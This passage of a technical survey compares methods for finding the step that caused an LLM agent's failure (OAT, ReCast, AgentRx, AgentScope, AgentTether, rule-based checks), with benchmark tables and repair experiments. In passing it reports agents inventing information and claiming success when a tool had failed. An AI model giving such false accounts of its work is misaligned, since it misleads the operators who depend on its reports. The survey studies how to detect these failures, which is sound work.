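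Accuracy also depends on whether the training data resemble the test data. ReCast learns from failed runs with labelled steps. When Jin and colleagues trained and tested it on different runs from the same collection, it found the labelled step in 84% of failures in AFTraj-2K and 91% in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When. When they trained it on a separate collection, its accuracy was only 27% and 36% on the two parts of TraceElephant they used.

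### Locating errors with successful runs alone

The strongest evidence that a model of healthy behaviour can locate errors comes from OAT (One-class Agent Tracing), which Yeh and colleagues published in July 2026.

OAT represents each step by the internal state of a language model, Qwen3.5-27B. It averages the last-layer activations over all the tokens in the step and compresses the result to a vector hₜ of 64 numbers. It then draws a smooth curve X(u) through these vectors, placing step t of a T-step run at u = t/T. The curve starts at u = 0 with the vector for the user's request.

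A small neural network f learns how a hidden state z should change as the run moves along this curve:

z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) (dX/dv) dv

This is a neural controlled differential equation. The starting state z(0) comes from the user's request, and the derivative dX/dv describes how fast and in what direction the actual run is moving. The derivative lets the prediction adapt to the path the agent took. Without it, each request would lead to only one predicted path, although an agent can often complete a task in several ways.

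A linear map turns z(u) into a reconstruction of the step, ĥₜ. Training on successful runs makes the squared difference between hₜ and ĥₜ small. On a failed run, the same difference is the anomaly score:

eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

The reconstruction can differ from the step even though the curve passes through it, because f has learned only the movements that occur in successful runs. OAT also has a gate, a second small network that weakens parts of dX/dv that look unlike the training data. The gate is meant to keep an unfamiliar kind of run from distorting the whole reconstruction.

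OAT identifies the responsible steps by either taking the three with the highest scores or flagging every step that scores above a threshold calibrated on successful runs. Both methods need the finished run, because a step's position depends on the total number of steps and the curve depends on later steps as well as earlier ones. OAT can therefore be used to examine failures after a run, but would need changes to raise alarms during one.

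### What OAT improves on

Yeh and colleagues ran an agent on tasks from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, and obtained 103 successful runs. They used 80% of these to train OAT and the rest to calibrate it. They then labelled the steps that contributed to failure in 88 failed runs, which averaged about seven steps. They also tested OAT on Who&When without retraining it on successful runs from that benchmark.

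The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged steps that are labelled as errors with the share of labelled errors that the method flags.

| Method | MCP-Atlas | Who&When |
|---|---|---|
| One random step | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| First step | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o, prompted with the log | 0.212 | 0.151 |
| GPT-5, prompted with the log | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Isolation forest, each step scored alone | 0.411 | not tested |
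| OAT, three highest scores | 0.420 | 0.225 |
| OAT, calibrated threshold | 0.435 | 0.211 |

The reported gains of 20 and 7 points are over the prompted language models. On MCP-Atlas these models are a weak baseline, because both did worse than choosing a step at random. Flagging every step would also have beaten them, with an F1 of about 0.35 in a run with the average length and number of errors.

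Isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector that ignores the order of the steps, is a more informative comparison. Its F1 is only 0.024 below OAT's best, though OAT ranks steps somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.629 against 0.589. So distance from healthy behaviour helps to locate errors on MCP-Atlas, but modelling the flow of the run adds little.

The ranking on Who&When is better evidence for OAT. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.584 for GPT-5, and the labelled step was among its three highest-scoring steps in 45% of runs. Most of this advantage depends on the gate, which added 0.172 to the AUROC. The advantage also depends on an adjustment that makes the Who&When activations statistically similar to those from MCP-Atlas. Yeh and colleagues fitted the adjustment to all the Who&When runs, without using their labels. When they fitted it only to runs that weren't being tested, every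 measure fell, and they describe the result as competitive with GPT-5.

A method that picks one step per run on Who&When and is right 22.5% of the time would also get an F1 of 0.225. According to its published figures, RAFFLES picks the labelled step in 44% of the 184 runs.

OAT takes 7 milliseconds to score a run from MCP-Atlas, compared with about 4 seconds for GPT-4o and 40 seconds for GPT-5. Yeh and colleagues describe OAT as 200 to 5,000 times faster than prompting, but this leaves out the time needed to obtain the activations. That time is negligible if the operator runs the agent's model and saves its activations during the run. Otherwise the operator has to pass the log through another model, which takes about a second on two high-end graphics processors and reduces the speedup to between 4 and 35 times.

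On Who&When, the first step that OAT flagged came before the labelled error in 68% of runs and after it in 32%. The early flags may be false alarms. Yeh and colleagues set the threshold to flag one healthy step in five, and the runs average 20 steps, so OAT would often flag a healthy step before the error by chance. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for their interpretation that OAT finds the onset of a failure more often than its later symptoms.

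Jin and colleagues tested OAT more strictly by counting only its highest-scoring step. The table includes ReCast as an example of a method that learns from labelled failures.

| Collection | Random step | OAT | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 16.4% | 9.7% | 45.4% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 5.8% | 5.2% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 12.6% | 3.5% | 35.7% |
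| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 5.9% | 17.4% | 27.0% |
| AFTraj-2K | 11.5% | 31.5% | 84.1% |
| Who&When Pro | 25.7% | 16.5% | 91.4% |

OAT beats random choice on only two of the six collections. These figures come from the developers of a competing method. They don't strictly contradict the earlier results, since the labelled step could often rank second or third, but it is surprising that OAT would rank that step in its top three in 45% of Who&When runs and first in only about 8%. Differences in how the two groups set up OAT may explain part of the gap.

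Jin and colleagues also examined whether the labelled steps stand out in the activations. They used the silhouette index, which is near 1 when two groups are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. For unprocessed activations or text embeddings, the best values were 0.17 on the hand-crafted runs and 0.03 on the algorithm-generated ones. Training on labelled failures raised these to 0.59 and 0.29. The activations therefore contain information about which step was responsible, but a method needs examples of failures to learn which differences matter.

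One of ReCast's two inputs measures distance from healthy behaviour by subtracting the average activation in successful runs. Removing that input lowered accuracy on Who&When from 41.6% to 40.1%, which is within the variation between training runs. When a method has labelled failures to learn from, comparing against successful runs seems to add little.

### The last step as a baseline

A method can also score well without examining the run. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests on τ-bench, always naming the last step was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures, depending on the agent and type of task. None of the methods they tried on those failures did as well. Their own, which names the step whose activation is farthest from those in successful runs, was right in 31%, 53% and 12%.

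Naming the last step does so well because of how they label omissions. For a harmful action, the label is the step that replay confirmed. An omission has no such step, so they label the point where the agent gave up, which is almost always at the end. Omissions made up 530 of the 596 failures in their main collection. Some runs are also very short. In one set of 34 failures, 14 consist of a single action, so any method that names a step gets those right.

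The advantage disappears when the labels come from replay alone. On 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best rule based on position was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for a random guess.

Language models do poorly at finding the responsible step in these runs, partly because they define it differently. On the longer runs of one agent, GPT-4o chose one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases, apparently because it was looking for an early root cause. Naagarajan and Streif told another model that when the failure is an omission, the responsible step is the one where the agent gave up. The model's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of runs and from 5% to 31% on another, but it still did worse than always naming the last step.

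To correct for position, they subtract the accuracy of the best simple rule from the accuracy of the method f:

L = Acc(f) − A_pos

A_pos is the accuracy of the best of three rules: always name the first step, always name the middle step, or always name the last step. The paper chooses the best rule on a random half of the runs, measures its accuracy on the other half, and averages over many such splits to avoid favouring a rule that fits the test data by luck. It then tests whether the lift, L, is reliably above zero, adjusting for the number of methods compared. A method that is right 60% of the time has a lift of 48 points if the best rule is right 12% of the time, but −7 points if the best rule is right 67% of the time.

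They applied the correction to the 30 combinations of method and benchmark that they could run themselves. Only six kept a reliable advantage, and all six used language models to look for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. None of the methods they tested on agents' runs kept a reliable advantage.

Several published methods keep an advantage on Who&When. Besides RAFFLES, Naagarajan and Streif considered AgenTracer, a language model trained on labelled failures; CHIEF, which builds a causal graph from the log; and CORRECT. They used the published accuracies because they could not run the specialised models.

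| Method | Runs | Step accuracy | Lift, in points | Reliable advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Algorithm-generated | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, given the task's correct answer | Algorithm-generated | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Algorithm-generated | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, not given the answer | Algorithm-generated | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best original Who&When method | Algorithm-generated | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
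| CHIEF | Hand-crafted | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Hand-crafted | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Hand-crafted | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | Hand-crafted | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Best original Who&When method | Hand-crafted | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

How strict the correction is depends on which rules it includes. On the algorithm-generated runs, always naming the second step is right 26% of the time, more often than the best original method. RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT are still much more accurate than that rule.

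Naagarajan and Streif did not test OAT. The closest method in their study, their own measure of distance from successful runs, did badly on omissions, but it ignores the order of the steps. In a rough comparison using figures from Jin and colleagues, OAT's highest-scoring step was right about 6 percentage points less often than always picking the first step on the algorithm-generated runs, and about 7 points less often than always picking the last step on the hand-crafted ones. Yeh and colleagues report 45% for OAT's top three steps, which should be compared with a rule that names three fixed positions, but they do not report that baseline.

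Omissions may be less of a problem for stronger agents. Replay confirmed a decisive step in none of one open model's airline failures, but in 63% of retail failures and 87% of telecom failures by GPT-4.1 on a newer version of τ-bench. The share also depends heavily on how a decisive step is defined. For a coding agent, 7.6% of failures had a confirmed decisive step when the test was whether a repaired program would pass, and 52.4% did when the test was whether the standard repair could still be applied to the code. Before using a method for finding the decisive step, an operator should check how many of the agent's failures have one.

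### When one error leads to another

Even in a run with a clear decisive error, the most anomalous step may be a consequence of it. Suppose a step's deviation from normal is

dₜ = a dₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where eₜ is any new error at step t and a is the share of the previous deviation that carries over. Let the agent make one error of size 2 at step 3. If a is 0.5, the deviations at steps 3, 4 and 5 are 2, 1 and 0.5, and the most anomalous step is the source. If a is 1.5, they are 2, 3 and 4.5, and a monitor that picks the largest would name step 5, which introduced no error.

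A causal model that subtracted the inherited part, a dₜ₋₁, would leave 2, 0 and 0 in both cases. But healthy runs may show only how small variations carry over, not how the agent reacts to a serious error.

Both patterns occur in Yeh and colleagues' examples for OAT. In one run, the agent had to find electric-vehicle charging stations near the oldest hospital in the United States. Its lookup failed, so it made up a hospital name at step 7, searched near the wrong place and gave a wrong answer. OAT gave step 7 the highest score and the final answer a more moderate one. In another run, the agent failed to choose the right tool at step 1 and reported at step 11 that it could not open the file. OAT missed step 1 and gave step 11 a high score. Yeh and colleagues randomly chose three runs in which OAT had found a labelled step and three in which it had found none, so the examples do not show how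 common either pattern is.

Liao and colleagues try to separate causes from consequences by reconstructing how information moves through the run. Their method, EMFA, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied its information. It then works forwards, using a language model to label where each deviation began, which steps passed it on and whether the agent corrected it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep pursuing the same goal without progress, because a loop may not come from a single piece of wrong information. Each search proposes at most two candidates, and EMFA uses a language model to estimate which one, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

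In the invented order-change run, the poor search at step 1 is a deviation that the agent recovered from. The misread price at step 3 is a source, the calculation at step 4 passes the error on, and the stored total at step 6 is the symptom. The failed check at step 5 is harder to classify, because EMFA normally treats later wrong steps as carriers of the first error but makes an exception for important decisions, and approving the figures could be one. EMFA would probably identify step 3 as the cause, because it gives priority to the earliest unrecovered error. But Liao and colleagues adopt the definition from Who&When, which gives step 1.

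EMFA does not rerun the agent to test its corrections. Liao and colleagues point out that this matches Who&When, whose labels come from expert judgement. EMFA's accuracy on Who&When therefore measures how often it agrees with the annotators, not how often its corrections would have made the run succeed.

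## Rules and constraints as diagnostic knowledge

An anomaly score above its threshold shows the operator that a run looks unusual, but a violation of a written rule also shows which requirement the run broke and where the evidence is. For instance, if the order-change agent breaks the rule that any price it passes on must appear in the lookup result, the operator can open the log at the reading step and compare the two prices.

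A constraint is a rule that someone can check against the record of a run. In consistency-based diagnosis, a constraint describes how one or more components behave when they work. If it is violated, those components form a conflict, meaning that at least one of them failed. The price rule involves only the reading component. A rule that the stored total must equal the quantity times the lookup price also involves the total and writing components, and any of the three could have broken it. Rules that involve fewer components therefore give more precise diagnoses, although neither rule explains why the agent misread the price.

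Someone still has to write the rules, and many agent tasks have none. AgentRx, a system from Microsoft Research, uses a language model to write rules for each run.

### How AgentRx writes and checks its rules

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, start from a run that has already failed, so their system does diagnosis and not detection.

Agent frameworks log their runs differently, so AgentRx first converts each log into a common format, a numbered list of steps that records who acted, which tool they called and what the tool returned.

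A language model then writes two sets of constraints. It derives the global constraints once, from the tool specifications and, if there is one, the policy document that the agent must follow. For example, the retail agent in τ-bench needs the customer's explicit consent before it changes an order, so one constraint requires a confirmation before every tool call that would change an order. The model derives the dynamic constraints from the task and the steps so far. Once a tool has returned a product's details, a new constraint can require the agent's later statements to match them.

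Each constraint C has a guard G, which determines whether the constraint applies at step k, and an assertion Φ, which tests whether the step satisfies it:

- If G(k) = 0, AgentRx skips the constraint at this step.
- If G(k) = 1, Φ(k) returns "satisfied" or "violated", together with the evidence.

In one τ-bench run, the agent looks up a T-shirt and tells the customer that 11 options are available. The guard selects this message because it comes from the agent and mentions T-shirts. The assertion, a short program, then finds the latest product lookup, counts the variants marked as available and compares this count with the number in the message. The two numbers differ, so AgentRx records a violation.

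A program can't check every constraint this way. To decide whether a customer consented, AgentRx gives a language model the relevant messages and a list of criteria, such as whether the agent named the order it was about to change. The model marks each criterion as clearly met, clearly not met or unclear, and only those clearly not met count as violations.

AgentRx collects the violations and their evidence in a validation log, ordered by step. A language model judge then reads the task, the whole run and this log, and names the responsible step and a category of cause. The judge may override a violation that the rest of the run contradicts, which is necessary because some generated constraints are wrong. The final diagnosis is therefore a language model's judgment, even when a program found the evidence.

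### Categories of cause

To test the system, Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs by hand, which took 62.5 hours. Microsoft Research's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduced AgentRx in March 2026 with a benchmark of 115 runs, so older figures describe that smaller set. The annotators first marked every failure in a run, then chose the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. They derived nine failure categories from the runs.

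| Category | What happened at the responsible step | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | The agent drew a wrong conclusion from what a tool or another agent returned | 52 |
| Instruction or plan not followed | The agent skipped a required action or added an unplanned one | 41 |
| Under-specified user intent | The agent lacked information that it needed from the user | 21 |
| Invention of information | The agent used a claim with no basis in the record, or dropped relevant information | 17 |
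| Misunderstood intent | The agent pursued the wrong goal or planned around a wrong assumption | 13 |
| Guardrail | A safety policy or a website's access restriction blocked the agent | 10 |
| System failure | The agent could not reach a tool | 8 |
| Unsupported request | No available tool could do what the user wanted | 6 |
| Invalid tool call | The call had missing or malformed arguments | 1 |

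The counts are calculated from the percentages that Barke and colleagues give for each collection, and they account for 169 of the 170 runs. They may be slightly off, since the paper's example of an invalid call comes from τ-bench, for which its percentages show no invalid calls. Even so, the kind of tool error that triggers a simple monitor is rare in these runs. In almost a third of the failures, the tool worked but the agent misread the result, as in the €50 order.

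Three annotators independently labelled the same 30 runs. Their agreement averaged 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All 30 runs came from the three collections that had shaped the categories, so agreement might be lower on unfamiliar agents. The figure also seems to reflect agreement on the category more than on the step, and annotators for other benchmarks have agreed less on the step.

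MAST, a catalogue by other researchers, divides failures differently. It draws on runs of seven agent frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). According to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), MAST puts its 14 failure modes into three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as a missing stopping condition; breakdowns between agents, such as one ignoring another's input; and missing or incorrect verification of results. When Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 MAST runs, it assigned 7.6% of them a category with no counterpart in MAST, such as a system failure.

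A failure catalogue also reflects the agents whose failures it was built from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that several MAST modes, including the loss of conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own private context. Those agents fail in ways that MAST does not list, for example when none of them discovers that another could have done the work.

One label can also mix up the kind of mistake with its effect. *AgentAtlas* (2026) separates them, so the shop's €150 order would be a misread observation that led to a wrong final state. The same mistake in another run might leak private data, and an operator would want to handle that case first. *HINTBench* (2026) instead classifies a risky step by the constraint it breaks. For example, if a tool returns an error but the agent reports success, the step violates the requirement that the agent's account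 match the actual state.

Categories defined this way can help operators write rules. *Maat* (2026) places fixed checks where one agent hands work to another and maps them to MAST failure modes. For example, a check for required fields addresses agents that withhold information. The mapping is conceptual, so it shows which failures each check is meant to catch but not how many it catches in practice.

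### How often AgentRx finds the step

Barke and colleagues compared AgentRx with the same judge without constraints. They also tested a checklist of yes-or-no questions that define each category. The table shows how often each version identified the exact step, with GPT-5 as the language model.

| Collection | Runs | Median steps | Judge alone | With violations | With checklist | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
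| τ-bench retail | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 39.3% |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 81.7% | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 34.1% | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Mixed sample from MAST and Who&When | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% | 55.6% | 61.5% |

Across all 170 runs, adding the violations raises accuracy from about 49% to 55%, which means roughly 11 more failures are located. The paper's headline figure of 75% is AgentRx's relative gain over an adapted version of the Who&When method, which found the step in 18.8% of the τ-bench failures. The headline accuracy for Flash, 82.5%, comes from using the checklist without the violations. Flash runs are also so short that a random guess would often be right.

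The log of violations helps the judge most on τ-bench, which has a written policy and well-specified tools. It helps little on Magentic-One, whose agents browse the web and handle files without a policy document. Annotators marked 295 failures in its 44 runs, so even a log of true violations leaves the judge many steps to choose from.

The judge's accuracy also depends on how AgentRx writes its constraints. On the mixed sample, the judge alone reached 51.9%. Its accuracy fell to 47.4% with constraints that the language model wrote all at once from the finished run, and rose to 61.5% with constraints written step by step. Barke and colleagues attribute such differences to long runs diluting the model's attention. On τ-bench, however, constraints written all at once did slightly better when combined with the checklist. AgentRx costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

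The benefit also depends on the judge. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, the violations and checklist together raised accuracy from 29.1% to 34.2% on τ-bench and from 61.9% to 69.8% on Flash, but made little difference on the other two collections.

Identifying the category is harder than the agreement among people might suggest. On τ-bench, AgentRx's best versions named the right category in 47% of failures, compared with 31% for the judge alone. In Barke and colleagues' breakdown by category, the judge with violations and checklist recognised every misread tool output but none of the failures from under-specified intent, which make up a third of the τ-bench failures. In one of these, the task called for a black lamp without specifying which of several. Such failures are hard to detect with rules because the agent's calls can all be valid when a necessary piece of information never entered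 the record.

Violations can also mislead the judge. In a Flash run, a database query failed because the agent could not reach the server, but most of the logged violations concerned how the agent had written the query. In a Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF, but AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the run much later, at step 51. The filter did block the run, but the evidence concerned a consequence of the error rather than the error itself, a problem that also affects anomaly scores.

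### AgentScope and neural invariants

AgentScope, the system presented in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), uses rules fixed in advance and has a language model decide whether a run breaks them.

AgentScope first turns the run into a graph. Each node is a step, with a structured summary of its purpose, the reasoning and action, and signals such as a claim that information is missing. The edges show which steps depend on which. The system then checks the graph against what Bi and colleagues call neural invariants, which are conditions that a sound run should meet and that a language model evaluates. For action mismatch, a violation occurs at step t if

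not aligned(purposeₜ₋₁, actionₜ, toolₜ, argumentsₜ)

where "aligned" is a call to a language model with a fixed prompt. If the shop's agent wrote that it would look up an order and then called the tool that changes orders, the model should return "not aligned".

Of these ten failure types, four concern reasoning, three concern control of the run (stopping too early, continuing after the answer, and looping), and three concern actions. Some of the distinctions help operators choose a repair. For example, when an agent claims that it lacks information, AgentScope searches the earlier steps for it. If the information is absent, the cause is insufficient context, and the operator should supply more. If it is present, the agent overlooked it, and adding more context could make the problem worse.

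AgentScope keeps all the violations as candidates until the final stage, when a language model selects the one that best explains the bad outcome, even if it was not the first mistake.

Bi and colleagues built the AgentErrata benchmark by injecting failures of these ten types into successful runs, which gave 303 failed runs with a known failure step and type. The next table compares AgentScope with the better of two Who&When methods that prompt a language model with the log. It shows how often each found the exact failure step without knowing the task's correct answer.

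| Language model | AgentErrata: AgentScope / prompting | Who&When, algorithm-generated | Who&When, hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.0% / 8.9% | 28.6% / 16.7% | 22.4% / 17.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31.4% / 3.3% | 25.4% / 25.4% | 22.4% / 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.0% / 17.8% | 36.5% / 34.1% | 25.9% / 15.5% |

AgentScope's large advantage is on AgentErrata, where its invariants check for exactly the types of failure that its developers injected. On Who&When, where other people chose and labelled the failures, the advantage is smaller and disappears with GPT-5.1. Bi and colleagues point out that Who&When usually labels the first mistake, while AgentScope often selects a later one in the same chain, which may partly explain the weaker results. AgentScope's best result on the algorithm-generated runs, 38.1% when given the correct answer, is well below the 51.6% published for RAFFLES.

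AgentScope also identified the right failure type in 44% to 46% of AgentErrata runs, compared with 18% to 21% for a prompted judge. A run counts as correct if any predicted type is right, so predicting more types makes a match more likely. The experiments compare the complete system with the prompted judges, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the invariants and how much from the graph.

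The checks are slow. Checking a four-step run took about 25 seconds and 7 language model calls, and checking a 120-step run took about 750 seconds and 242 calls. An operator could check a few failed runs a day this way, but probably not every run.

### Three checks without a language model

Dubey wrote three checks as ordinary programs, which need neither a model of healthy behaviour nor a threshold.

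The first check recomputes the total the agent reports, using only the tool results the agent received in that run. For the shop's faulty order, it would multiply the €40 in the lookup result by three, get €120 and flag the reported €150. The second confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. The third compares each tool result with the shapes the tool can return, so it can raise an alarm as soon as a malformed result arrives.

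Dubey tested the first two on the same runs as the learned monitor based on an echo-state network. The agent normally ran at a temperature of 0.2, and Dubey also tested it at 0.9.

| Runs | Caught by total check | Caught by total and required-call checks | False alarms, checks | Caught by learned monitor | False alarms, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 60% | 96% | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
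| Temperature 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| 120 new runs, checks unchanged | 54% | 93% | 0 of 64 | not reported | not reported |

At the normal temperature, the total check caught only slightly more failures than the monitor. Its main advantage is that it raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, though that result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%.

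The required-call check adds a lot because it reveals omissions, even when the agent stops early and politely. But someone must know in advance which calls a task requires, which is easier for an order change than for open-ended research.

The third row matters because Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures among the runs at temperature 0.2. For the repeat, Dubey froze the checks and collected 120 runs on new tasks. The checks caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of eight hallucinated answers. On the same 120 tasks with an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, the unchanged checks caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the 10 healthy runs. The learned monitor did little better than chance when Dubey moved it to a Llama agent without recalibration. Correct totals are the same whichever model an agent uses, so a rule that checks them still works after a change of model, unlike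 a statistical picture of normal behaviour.

The tool-result check flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of runs in which Dubey had corrupted the content the agent received and 44% of looping runs, but none of the other injected failures. In 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, the alarm came within one step of the failure's start.

### From a failed check to a repair

An operator can also give a named violation back to the agent. Dubey took 55 runs with wrong answers, rolled each back to its last step that gathered facts, and let the agent continue from there with different hints. The table averages three repeats. The p-values compare each hint with resampling, which is the same rollback without a hint.

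| What the agent received after the rollback | Runs recovered | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 16% | control |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 0.0005 |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% | 0.0347 |
| The finding, including values | 36% | 0.0192 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 |

A fifth policy, which Dubey calls adaptive, recovered 21% (p = 0.61). Dubey made five comparisons with one control, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level from 0.05 to 0.01. At that level, only naming the failed check does reliably better than resampling. The results for the two hints that recovered 36% are suggestive. The tests also don't show that naming the check is better than a general instruction to check again, since Dubey compared each hint only with resampling.

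Naming the check raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. It fixed 25 failed runs and broke none, because the checks had not flagged any correct run. A method with frequent false alarms would send correct runs through the same process and might break some.

Surprisingly, the agent recovered no more often when the hint included values than when it only named the check, even though the values included the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases. The gain therefore can't come from giving the agent the answer. It may come from directing the agent's attention to the right part of the work, but the experiment doesn't test this.

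Retrying helps little when the tool itself is broken, because the agent gets the same bad result again. In a separate test with five runs for each type of injected failure, retrying fixed four of the five cases of goal drift and no failures of any other type. In runs where the agent got stuck in a loop, the benefit was that the run ended after 10 steps instead of 30.

### What a set of rules leaves out

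A rule catches only failures that its author, human or model, anticipated. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), 36 of 60 runs by a coding agent show an explicit failure signal after the agent's first edit. In the other 24, the agent fails silently, usually by submitting a patch that doesn't solve the problem, so a rule that looks for error messages would find nothing. The operator would need a rule about what the patch should do, such as a test it must pass, and writing that test can be as hard as the original task.

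Having a language model write the rules increases coverage but introduces mistakes. The program for the T-shirt count looks for a number directly before the word "available" and otherwise takes the first number in the message. If the agent had written "We have 3 sizes, and 11 options are available", the program would have compared 3 with the product data and could have reported a false violation. Barke and colleagues offer an optional stage in which a language model removes constraints likely to give false alarms. An operator whose rules will run on thousands of orders could instead test them on healthy runs first, as Dubey did.

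Loose rules miss some failures. Dubey also built a check that requires every amount of money in the agent's output to come from a tool result or follow from tool results by arithmetic. It raised no false alarms on nine healthy runs, but caught only 6 of 11 cases in which Dubey had provoked the agent into using made-up figures. Such a rule has to allow arithmetic because agents legitimately add and multiply, so an invented number can pass if it happens to equal some combination of real ones.

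Like the learned monitor, these checks miss a plausible but false value from a tool. Suppose the shop's database lists the €40 lamp at €50. The price appears in the lookup result, the total follows from it, the agent makes every required call, and the result has the right shape, so the order passes every rule even though it is wrong. To catch the error, the shop needs an outside reference, such as the supplier's price list or the customer's original receipt.

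## Architectures that join a detector to a diagnostic stage

An operator who wants both alarms and explanations can check every run with a fast detector and start a slower diagnosis only for the runs it flags. At AgentRx's $0.18 per run, diagnosing 10,000 runs would cost $1,800. If a detector flagged 500 of them, diagnosis would cost $90, and a detector such as Dubey's adds less than a millisecond per step. But the diagnosis starts from the detector's output, and if that is a single score, almost everything about what went wrong still has to be found.

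### What the detector passes on

The order-change agent that stored €150 instead of €120 shows how much the options differ.

| Passed to the diagnostic stage | Example | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A bare alarm | The run is unusual | Search the whole run |
| An alarm time | The score crossed its threshold at step 4 | Search backwards from step 4 |
| A vector of residuals | Price off by €10, multiplication off by €0, writing off by €0 | Find the parts that could produce this pattern |
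| A sequence of symbols | Look up, read, calculate, write | Compare the sequence with rules or with other runs |

An alarm usually marks the latest time the error could have happened. A detector that accumulates small deviations, such as CUSUM, may raise an alarm several steps after the error.

A vector of residuals helps narrow down which part failed. Suppose the monitor can read the database and computes three differences: the price the agent used minus the database price, the total it calculated minus its price times the quantity, and the stored total minus the calculated one. The misread price gives (10, 0, 0), which points to the lookup or the reading. If the agent had read €40 correctly but multiplied wrongly, the vector would be (0, 30, 0). A detector that compared only the stored total with the expected €120 would report an error of €30 in both cases.

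A sequence of symbols keeps the order of events but can lose their content. "Look up, read, calculate, write" can describe both a correct run and a faulty one, so no rule about the sequence alone could separate them. Either the symbols need to include values from the events, or the diagnostic stage needs to check the log.

Engineers joined detectors to diagnostic stages before language-model agents existed. NASA's ground diagnostic prototype for the Ares I-X rocket combined a learned monitor, a fault-isolation model and a rule engine. Jung and colleagues (2018) combined residuals from a model of the system with anomaly classifiers.

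### Suspicious steps: AgentTether

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses detectors to pick out suspicious parts of a run and passes those parts to a language model. The system starts only after an outcome check has found that the run failed, so it doesn't rely on the detectors to raise the alarm.

AgentTether divides the log into steps, each with the context, the agent's stated reasoning, the action and the result. It then connects the steps in a graph. Some edges join consecutive steps, and others join steps that share something, such as a record or an error message. If the shop's agent fetches an order at step 2 and uses it at step 9, an edge connects those two steps directly.

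Two detectors score the steps. Zhao and colleagues trained the first, a graph neural network, on 21,143 successful runs, nearly all of them command-line or programming tasks. The network learned to recover hidden details of a step, such as its tool or status, and the links around it. A step gets a high score if these are hard to predict from its surroundings. The second detector, an isolation forest, compares each step only with others in the same run, so it needs no data from earlier runs.

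AgentTether keeps the highest-scoring step and its neighbours from each suspicious region and passes them to a language model, along with evidence of how the run failed. The model identifies the root cause and the step at which the run left a recoverable path, and it gives hints for another attempt. The agent then retries the task with this guidance. AgentTether also records which corrections have worked and can repeat the guidance to the agent during the run.

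Zhao and colleagues tested this on τ-bench's customer-service tasks. An agent built on Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of 261 tasks, and each method had up to three more attempts at those tasks.

| Method | All 123 failures repaired | 83 banking failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 43.1% | 26.5% |
| Retry with the evaluator's assessment | 39.0% | 20.5% |
| Retry after the agent's own reflection | 44.7% | 26.5% |
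| AgentTether, diagnosis only | 60.2% | 47.0% |
| AgentTether, with reminders | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| With reminders, but without the model of successful runs | 46.3% | 27.7% |
| With reminders, but without the record of corrections | 52.0% | 34.9% |

Without its model of successful runs, AgentTether repaired barely more banking failures than plain retries did. This is stronger evidence than most work on locating errors provides that a model of healthy behaviour can help diagnosis, especially since none of the training runs came from τ-bench.

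It is less clear how the model helps. In 78 of the banking failures, the agent took a wrong action or omitted a required one. The suspicious regions contained the earliest such error in 56 of them, but the more of each run the regions cover, the more often they would contain it by chance. The step the detectors scored highest was a poor guide to the error's location. It was a median of 5.5 steps away, compared with 6.0 for a rule that favours recent steps. The benefit may come from giving the language model a shorter log that usually still includes the error.

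An agent may also fail to act on a correct diagnosis. When Zhao and colleagues gave guidance only at the start of a new attempt, 71% of attempts still followed it at step 5, and about half did by step 13. Adding reminders repaired 13 banking tasks that diagnosis alone had not, but three tasks that diagnosis alone had repaired failed with reminders (p = 0.021). In those three, AgentTether intervened about 29 times per task, and the repeated warnings may have led the agent to keep replanning instead of acting. Reminders had no reliable effect on retail or airline tasks.

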